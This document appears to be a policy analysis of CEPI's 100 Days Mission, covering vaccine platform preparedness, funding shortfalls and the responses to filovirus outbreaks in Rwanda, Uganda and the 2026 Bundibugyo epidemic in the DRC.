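A vaccine platform allows a fast response only if somebody is already using it. Most of Kim and colleagues' framework is a checklist of what a developer should have in place before an emergency, covering the production process, formulation, laboratory tests, supplies and factories.

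Before an outbreak, the developer should run the same process with several vaccines and discuss it with regulators, so that both know what a normal batch looks like. It can then pool stability data from those vaccines to predict a new one's shelf life instead of waiting months to measure it. It needs contracts that guarantee raw materials in an emergency, with more than one supplier for anything critical. Factories and quality-control laboratories near likely outbreaks should already have received the technology, passed inspection and agreed to free up capacity. Staff need training and rehearsals.

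All this decays if nobody uses it. CEPI would prefer each platform to have a commercial product, such as a routine vaccine, that keeps the factory busy between outbreaks. This is the best answer anyone has to the problem of idle factories, but it makes preparedness depend on finding products that sell.

The checklist is long because the schedule has almost no spare time. In the 100-day case, the developer makes and releases doses for the trial in as little as six weeks, then has about eight weeks to validate the tests and show that the process gives consistent results. These steps take 98 days in total, so a single failed batch could make the developer miss the deadline. Full validation would continue for another 100 days after the emergency authorisation.

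There is decent evidence that mature platforms save this sort of time. CEPI points out that updated mRNA vaccines for new strains of COVID-19 took as little as two to three months. Those updates were the easiest case, because the virus and factories were the same and regulators had already seen data from a vast number of doses. Monoclonal antibodies, laboratory-made copies of immune proteins, are a second example. Developers had won approval for more than 100 of them before the pandemic, and several COVID-19 antibodies reached human trials at least 75 per cent faster than usual.

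CEPI's own platforms are much less mature. It supports more than 30 at an early stage, and by 2031 it wants to take at least three more technologies to a first safety trial and one of those to Phase 2a. This target doesn't require any of them to have a licensed product, although CEPI considers a licence the strongest basis for rapid authorisation. Most national regulators also lack clear rules for accepting data from a platform's earlier vaccines. For the next few years, a 100-day vaccine would almost certainly have to use an established company's technology, and CEPI admits that it can negotiate better access terms when it has funded a platform from the start.

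CEPI is now using H5 influenza, the group that includes H5N1 bird flu, to practise passing work from one partner to the next. Houston Methodist Research Institute designs an antigen, the Serum Institute of India makes the vaccine, the UK Health Security Agency tests it in ferrets, and Britain's medicines regulator checks its potency.

The exercise also compares a natural H5 antigen with one that AI helped to design to cover many strains, and the ferret tests should show which protects better. CEPI's main result in computational vaccine design so far is a COVID-19 vaccine it funded, which it calls the first computationally designed medical product approved by a WHO-listed regulator. The vaccine shows that this approach can work against a virus whose antigen scientists already understood, but finding an antigen for a neglected virus family is harder. CEPI is also building an AI system, the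 Pandemic Preparedness Engine, to help with tasks from ranking threats to designing trials. CEPI worries that AI could also help someone design a dangerous virus, and it plans to invest in defences against such pathogens.

### A thin pipeline with few funders

In its January 2026 review, the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat concluded that the 100-day target is "not yet achievable in many areas". Its scorecard tracks funding, products in development and supporting conditions such as regulatory readiness. Combined research funding for tests, treatments and vaccines fell again in the 2024 financial year. Vaccines are the best funded of the three, but they too have gaps in late-stage development. For many viral families, early laboratory work has not led to candidates ready for human trials, so CEPI's difficulty in moving vaccines forward is common.

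Funding also comes from very few sources. The secretariat's previous review found that the US government supplied 60 per cent of global research funding in this field, or 68 per cent when COVID-19 is excluded. In 2025 the United States closed its network of antiviral research centres and Project NextGen, which was developing better COVID-19 vaccines. In May it cancelled Moderna's contract for an mRNA vaccine against pandemic influenza. In August the health department began winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. Health secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. argued that these vaccines protect poorly against respiratory infections.

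Even if that argument holds for routine use, the cuts directly hurt the 100-day goal, because mRNA is the platform developers can adapt most quickly and the one with the most safety data. CEPI has replaced a little of the money, agreeing in December 2025 to pay up to $54.3 million towards a Phase 3 trial of Moderna's influenza vaccine. But its $3.6 billion budget for the next five years averages about $720 million a year, which is too little to take over the American role.

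### What three quarters of the high-risk families means

CEPI 3.0 aims to cover about 75 per cent of the viral families that WHO's experts consider most dangerous. Ravelo (2026), in *CEPI seeks $2.5B to address health threats, including AI-enabled risks*, quotes CEPI's deputy chief executive, Aurélia Nguyen, as saying the strategy would cover "over three-quarters of the threats" if fully funded.

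Counting every virus family equally overstates how much of the danger CEPI would cover, because the planned scope leaves out orthomyxoviruses, flaviviruses and picornaviruses. The first family includes influenza, which has caused four pandemics since 1918, and the second includes dengue, Zika and yellow fever. A fair defence of the choice is that companies already make influenza vaccines every year, and CEPI's money achieves more where nobody else is working.

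CEPI also commits to less than the word "cover" suggests. For nine families, it promises to contribute to a shared knowledge base from which scientists could quickly design an antigen. It promises four new exemplar vaccines that reach at least Phase 1. By Kim and colleagues' definitions, a family with an antigen design but no dose and safety data is in the group that needs 150 to 180 days. Only families with a prototype well into human trials could qualify for 100 days, and only for a new virus close enough to that prototype. Today that means coronaviruses, poxviruses and perhaps some filoviruses. Arenaviruses, paramyxoviruses and phenuiviruses could join them if the Phase 2 trials go well.

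CEPI says it may add flaviviruses and orthomyxoviruses if it has the money.

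## What outbreaks from 2024 to 2026 have shown

Responders have used parts of the 100-day plan in three filovirus outbreaks since 2024. Experimental vaccines against the viruses in Rwanda and Uganda already existed when those outbreaks began, but developers had to make one for the 2026 outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo (DRC).

### Outbreaks with a vaccine on the shelf

Rwanda declared an outbreak of Marburg virus on 27 September 2024. Three days later, its regulator approved the import of an experimental vaccine that the Sabin Vaccine Institute, an American non-profit, had ready to ship, according to *Aligning Licensure and Recommended Use to Expedite Vaccine Access*. Sabin's *10 Days From Marburg Outbreak Declaration to Vaccination* reports that the doses arrived within nine days of the declaration and that health workers began receiving them the next day. Sabin sent more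 than 2,700 doses in total. By the time the outbreak ended in December, 66 people had fallen ill and 15 of them, or 23 per cent, had died. Marburg usually kills about half of those who fall ill.

Nobody knows how much the vaccine contributed. Sabin's *Q&A* describes a single-arm trial, which had no unvaccinated group for comparison. Hospital care probably contributed more to the low death rate, because the vaccine went mainly to health workers who were not ill.

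Kim and colleagues also cite the 2024 mpox emergency, when vaccines received emergency authorisation for children within 100 days of the declaration. That literally meets the deadline, but regulators had already approved the vaccines for adults.

Uganda's 2022 and 2025 outbreaks of Sudan virus, a relative of Ebola virus, showed the value of having vaccine doses already in the country. In 2022, three experimental vaccines arrived about 80 days after the outbreak was declared. The outbreak ended before anyone could use them, according to *Filovirus vaccines as a response paradigm for emerging infectious diseases*. One of the vaccines stayed in cold storage in Uganda. The country declared a new outbreak on 30 January 2025 and enrolled the first trial participant four days later.

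*Implementing an intra outbreak ring vaccination clinical trial* (Muttamba, Bosa and colleagues, 2026) describes those four days. The team called up staff it had trained in 2022. The next day, it got ethical and regulatory clearance for a protocol it had kept up to date since 2022. It then set up cold storage, rehearsed the trial and collected the vaccine from the national medical stores. Makerere University's Lung Institute paid the first bills while the sponsors processed the funding.

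The Sudan virus vaccine trial was the first to test such a vaccine's efficacy during an outbreak, but it has not yet shown whether the vaccine works. The team randomised 17 groups of contacts and has not published the full results, according to *Five Hot Topics in Tropical Medicine*. The outbreak ended in April after 14 cases and four deaths, according to IAVI (2025), the non-profit that developed the vaccine. *From reactive trials to regional vaccine sovereignty* (Ugwu, Ugwu and colleagues, 2026) notes that robust evidence of efficacy is hard to get from an outbreak this small, however quickly the trial starts.

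A trial can start within days if doses, trained staff and a protocol are already in place. Neither country's experience tested whether anyone can develop a new vaccine in 100 days.

### The Bundibugyo epidemic on two clocks

The DRC declared an outbreak of Bundibugyo virus on 15 May 2026. The virus had caused only two known outbreaks before, in Uganda in 2007 and in the DRC in 2012, and no vaccine against it had entered human trials. WHO declared a public health emergency of international concern on 17 May. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat took that date as Day Zero and publicly tracked the next 100 days, with updates every 15 days.

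CEPI often counts from the first report of cases to WHO instead. *100 days into the Bundibugyo emergency, unprecedented speed is still not enough*, which Lurie and Kelland wrote for CEPI, puts that report 12 days before the PHEIC, or around 5 May.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since first report | Days since PHEIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5 May | First report of cases to WHO | 0 | −12 |
| 17 May | WHO declares a PHEIC | 12 | 0 |
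| By 20 May | CEPI activates six networks | 15 | 3 |
| About 23 July | First volunteer receives Oxford's vaccine | About 80 | About 67 |
| 31 July | WHO's advisers recommend a trial of Ervebo | 87 | 75 |
| 4 August | First volunteers receive Moderna's vaccine | 91 | 79 |
| 25 August | Day 100 of the IPPS clock; no approved vaccine | 112 | 100 |
| 23 October | Efficacy trial begins, with Ervebo | 171 | 159 |
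| 30 November | Oxford's vaccine joins the trial | 209 | 197 |

CEPI moved quickly at the start. Its six networks of institutions, which had agreed beforehand to help in an outbreak, cover immunology laboratories, animal models, epidemiology, manufacturing, clinical research and regulation. Within two weeks CEPI had also awarded its first contracts, to three partners using different vaccine technologies. The Serum Institute of India then took 14 days to make enough of the active ingredient of Oxford's vaccine for the first trials, close to its Rift Valley fever record. CEPI's *100 Days into the Bundibugyo response* (2026) counts these 14 days from when the institute received the essential materials, so they cover only a small part of the 67 days between the PHEIC and the first injection.

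The 2026 response was faster than the response to the West African Ebola epidemic, when WHO took 138 days from the first report to declare an emergency and it took more than twice as long as in 2026 for the first volunteer to receive a new vaccine. The comparison with COVID-19 is mixed. Oxford gave its first COVID-19 dose 114 days after WHO learned of the disease on 31 December 2019, and was about five weeks faster in 2026. Moderna took 91 days in 2026, about two weeks longer than the 76 days it took for COVID-19.

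Both companies' vaccines were still in Phase 1 on day 100, and the partners were still writing the protocol for an efficacy trial. By then the DRC had confirmed 5,515 cases and 2,642 deaths (Cullinan, *Ebola at 100 Days*, 2026). By 2 December the totals had reached 12,550 cases and 6,209 deaths (WHO, *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus*, 2026), making the outbreak the second largest after the West African epidemic. More than half of the confirmed cases therefore came after day 100, the 100 Days Mission's target for having a vaccine ready.

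### A licensed vaccine for a different virus

Doctors had a licensed Ebola vaccine from the first day. Ervebo, made by the American company Merck (known outside North America as MSD), protects against the Zaire species, and an international stockpile already held doses. No one knew whether it would help against Bundibugyo. The two viruses' surface proteins share only about 65 per cent of their amino acids, according to Ugwu and colleagues, and antibodies can fail even where the sequences match.

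In May, WHO's advisory group on candidate vaccines did not prioritise Ervebo for a trial. It reversed that advice on 31 July, after new data suggested possible cross-protection (IPPS, *Day 100*, 2026). Two weeks later, advisers to the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC) found no reliable evidence that Ervebo prevents Bundibugyo disease in people. They still recommended a trial among patients' contacts and, separately, giving the vaccine to frontline workers under a study protocol.

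The stockpile's managers released 70,000 doses of Ervebo, 20,000 for the trial and 50,000 for health workers, and the first shipment reached Kinshasa on 21 August, day 96. Offering health workers a vaccine unproven against Bundibugyo was defensible because Ebola had infected 160 of them and killed 43, and Ervebo's safety record was good. WHO's advisers still expected a vaccine designed for Bundibugyo to work best.

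The trial, called Tumaini, vaccinated its first participants on 23 October, according to Xinhua's *Major Ebola vaccine trial begins in DR Congo as outbreak continues* (2026). The DRC's national biomedical research institute and the University of Antwerp lead the trial. Epicentre's *First participant vaccinated in pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial in DRC* (2026) describes its adaptive platform design, which lets researchers add new vaccines as they become ready.

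Tumaini uses ring vaccination. When a laboratory confirms a case, a team traces the patient's contacts and offers them a vaccine. These contacts are at much higher risk than the general population, so researchers need far fewer participants to learn whether a vaccine works. Gavi's *Can two new vaccines help turn the tide against Bundibugyo Ebola?* (2026) says the trial will assess protection against severe disease and death.

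Africa CDC's advisers used a 2015 trial of Ervebo in Guinea as their model. Researchers randomly assigned whole rings to vaccination either immediately or after 21 days, then compared how many people fell ill. They counted only illness that began at least ten days after assignment, because anyone who fell ill sooner had probably caught the virus before the vaccine could act.

The method depends on good contact tracing. In the eight weeks to early December, teams followed up between 79 and 84 per cent of known contacts each week, short of the 95 per cent target, and did worst in Nord Kivu, one of the two worst-hit provinces. Contacts whom nobody has listed never enter a ring. But Tumaini has plenty of cases, so it is much more likely than Uganda's trial to produce an answer.

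WHO's advisers recommended both new vaccines for the Tumaini trial in early November, after reviewing animal and Phase 1 data. Oxford's vaccine entered the trial on 30 November. Moderna's had not yet entered, though doses had reached the DRC, according to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). No efficacy results from the trial have been reported yet for any vaccine.

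### What cost time

The virus spread undetected at first because GeneXpert, the usual field test for Ebola, looks for the Zaire species and missed Bundibugyo. IPPS's *Day 15 of the 100 Days Mission Ebola Clock* (2026) calls this gap critical. CEPI estimates that less than two weeks passed between the first case and the first report to WHO, which would put the first case in late April. That is hard to believe, because there were about 500 suspected cases and more than 170 deaths by 22 May, according to ANRS MIE's *Emergency Scientific Consultation* (2026), the record of an expert meeting co-hosted by the French infectious disease agency. Ebola typically takes a week or more to cause symptoms, so even if many of the suspected cases were something else, the virus had probably been spreading for longer than CEPI estimates.

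Think Global Health's *Charting Ebola Responses* (2026) reports that many critics blame American cuts to foreign aid and disease control for weakening surveillance, while others fault WHO for sharing the news slowly or point to the remoteness of the area. Vaccine developers could have done nothing about any of these problems. But once laboratories had the right tests, capacity grew from 30 to 3,000 tests a day within eight weeks.

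Developers also began with very little data. They had antigen designs and survivors' blood samples from earlier filovirus research, but nobody had substantial data on a Bundibugyo vaccine made with a rapid platform. Suitable animal models were scarce, and CEPI's network had to find new partners to test the candidates. The laboratory network had tests, reagents and survivor samples, but moving samples across borders required agreements that nobody had negotiated in advance. The networks still helped. A researcher at the Uganda Virus Research Institute told CEPI that the team would have been "just observing" without the earlier investment.

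CEPI also concedes that scientists still could not quickly measure immune responses to the virus. That ruled out the planned shortcut of authorising a vaccine based on immune data, so a Bundibugyo vaccine could not be authorised before an efficacy trial.

Setting up that trial took longer than anything else on the vaccine side. Ervebo needed no development, yet 84 days passed between the WHO group's recommendation and the first vaccination in Tumaini. On 13 October the trial still lacked ethical and regulatory approval, according to CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026). Uganda had set up a trial in four days in 2025. Eastern Congo is a much harder place to run a trial, but two trials of treatments in the same epidemic began enrolling within seven to nine weeks of the PHEIC. IPPS's *A hundred days into an Ebola outbreak, the world moved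 fast* credits their speed to master protocols that researchers had written beforehand. Of all the delays, the vaccine trial's late start looks the easiest to prevent.

Funding was also short. In August CEPI appealed for $128 million in emergency funding and warned that late-stage trials would otherwise be delayed. The wider African response plan sought $518 million, of which donors had disbursed $333.2 million. It is hard to tell how many days of delay the shortage caused, because CEPI made its warnings in a fundraising appeal and the European Commission, the US State Department, South Korea and Italy have all since backed the vaccine programme.

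Insecurity slowed the response. The Red Cross counted 11 violent incidents in the first 100 days, which injured 12 volunteers. Sixty per cent of deaths in the six weeks before day 100 happened outside Ebola treatment centres, which indicates that many patients were either reaching care too late or avoiding it. WHO reported in December that insecurity was still rising in the affected areas.

### Getting a successful vaccine to people

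CEPI wants to bring at least two Bundibugyo vaccines to emergency authorisation, and all its contracts for them include access terms. The Serum Institute has made about 620,000 doses of Oxford's vaccine for trials and wider use, before anyone knows whether it works. Gavi has offered up to $40 million for early access to experimental doses and later purchases of approved vaccines through UNICEF, the United Nations children's agency.

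This is a better start than COVAX had, since doses and some of the money exist before the vaccine has been shown to work. But in August CEPI's list of unresolved questions still included who would pay if a vaccine harmed someone, how to reach displaced people and whether countries were ready to authorise and deliver the vaccine. CEPI also wanted to know whether giving people Ervebo first would affect how willing communities were to accept the new vaccines.

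The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, a group of senior public figures and health experts, thinks too many questions remain open about what happens after a successful trial, despite some public commitments on price and volume. One member, Michel Kazatchkine, told Cullinan that the world had learned to develop vaccines at extraordinary speed but not to guarantee that they reach the people who need them.

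### Two readings of the response

Lurie and Kelland conclude that the 100 Days Mission is ambitious but "within reach". In CEPI's *Bundibugyo and the 100 Days Mission* (2026), Aurélia Nguyen calls the epidemic a "real-world stress test" and rejects the idea that the mission failed. Nguyen points out that CEPI set the goal for pandemic threats, and accepts that the mission is not yet operational for every threat.

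Groups outside CEPI were more pessimistic. IPPS called the speed remarkable but argued that it did not amount to readiness, because by day 100 there was still no approved treatment, no licensed vaccine and no test that health workers could use outside a hospital or laboratory. In *We Are Losing the Fight Against the Bundibugyo Ebola Outbreak* (2026), the Panel asked above all for testing, treatment centres, safe burials and the trust of local communities. Uganda's experience lends this some support, since the country shared the outbreak at the start but was free of Ebola by day 100 without a proven vaccine.

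CEPI's optimism is justified for design, manufacturing and the first human trials, which all went faster than in 2014. It is much harder to justify for the whole process up to authorisation. By Kim and colleagues' criteria, the timeline of 150 to 180 days applied to Bundibugyo, a disease deadly enough to make early authorisation easier to defend. But day 180 after the PHEIC declaration fell on 13 November, more than two weeks before the first Bundibugyo-specific vaccine entered an efficacy trial.

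The 2026 epidemic alone can't show how many days CEPI's networks saved, partly because there is no control group. The comparison with West Africa mixes the networks' effect with the effects of a decade of research and a much quicker declaration by WHO. Filoviruses have also been studied far more than most viral families, as CEPI acknowledges, so the same organisations would probably have been slower against a neglected family.

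In a respiratory pandemic, rich countries would be in danger themselves, so money and trial sites would probably become available sooner. Widespread infection would also let researchers measure efficacy without tracing contacts through a conflict zone. But the virus would be harder to contain. Vaccinating rings of contacts can work against Ebola because it spreads mainly through direct contact with the body fluids of people who are ill or have died. A virus that spreads through the air before people feel ill would spread faster than health workers could vaccinate contacts, and countries would need billions of doses instead of hundreds of thousands.
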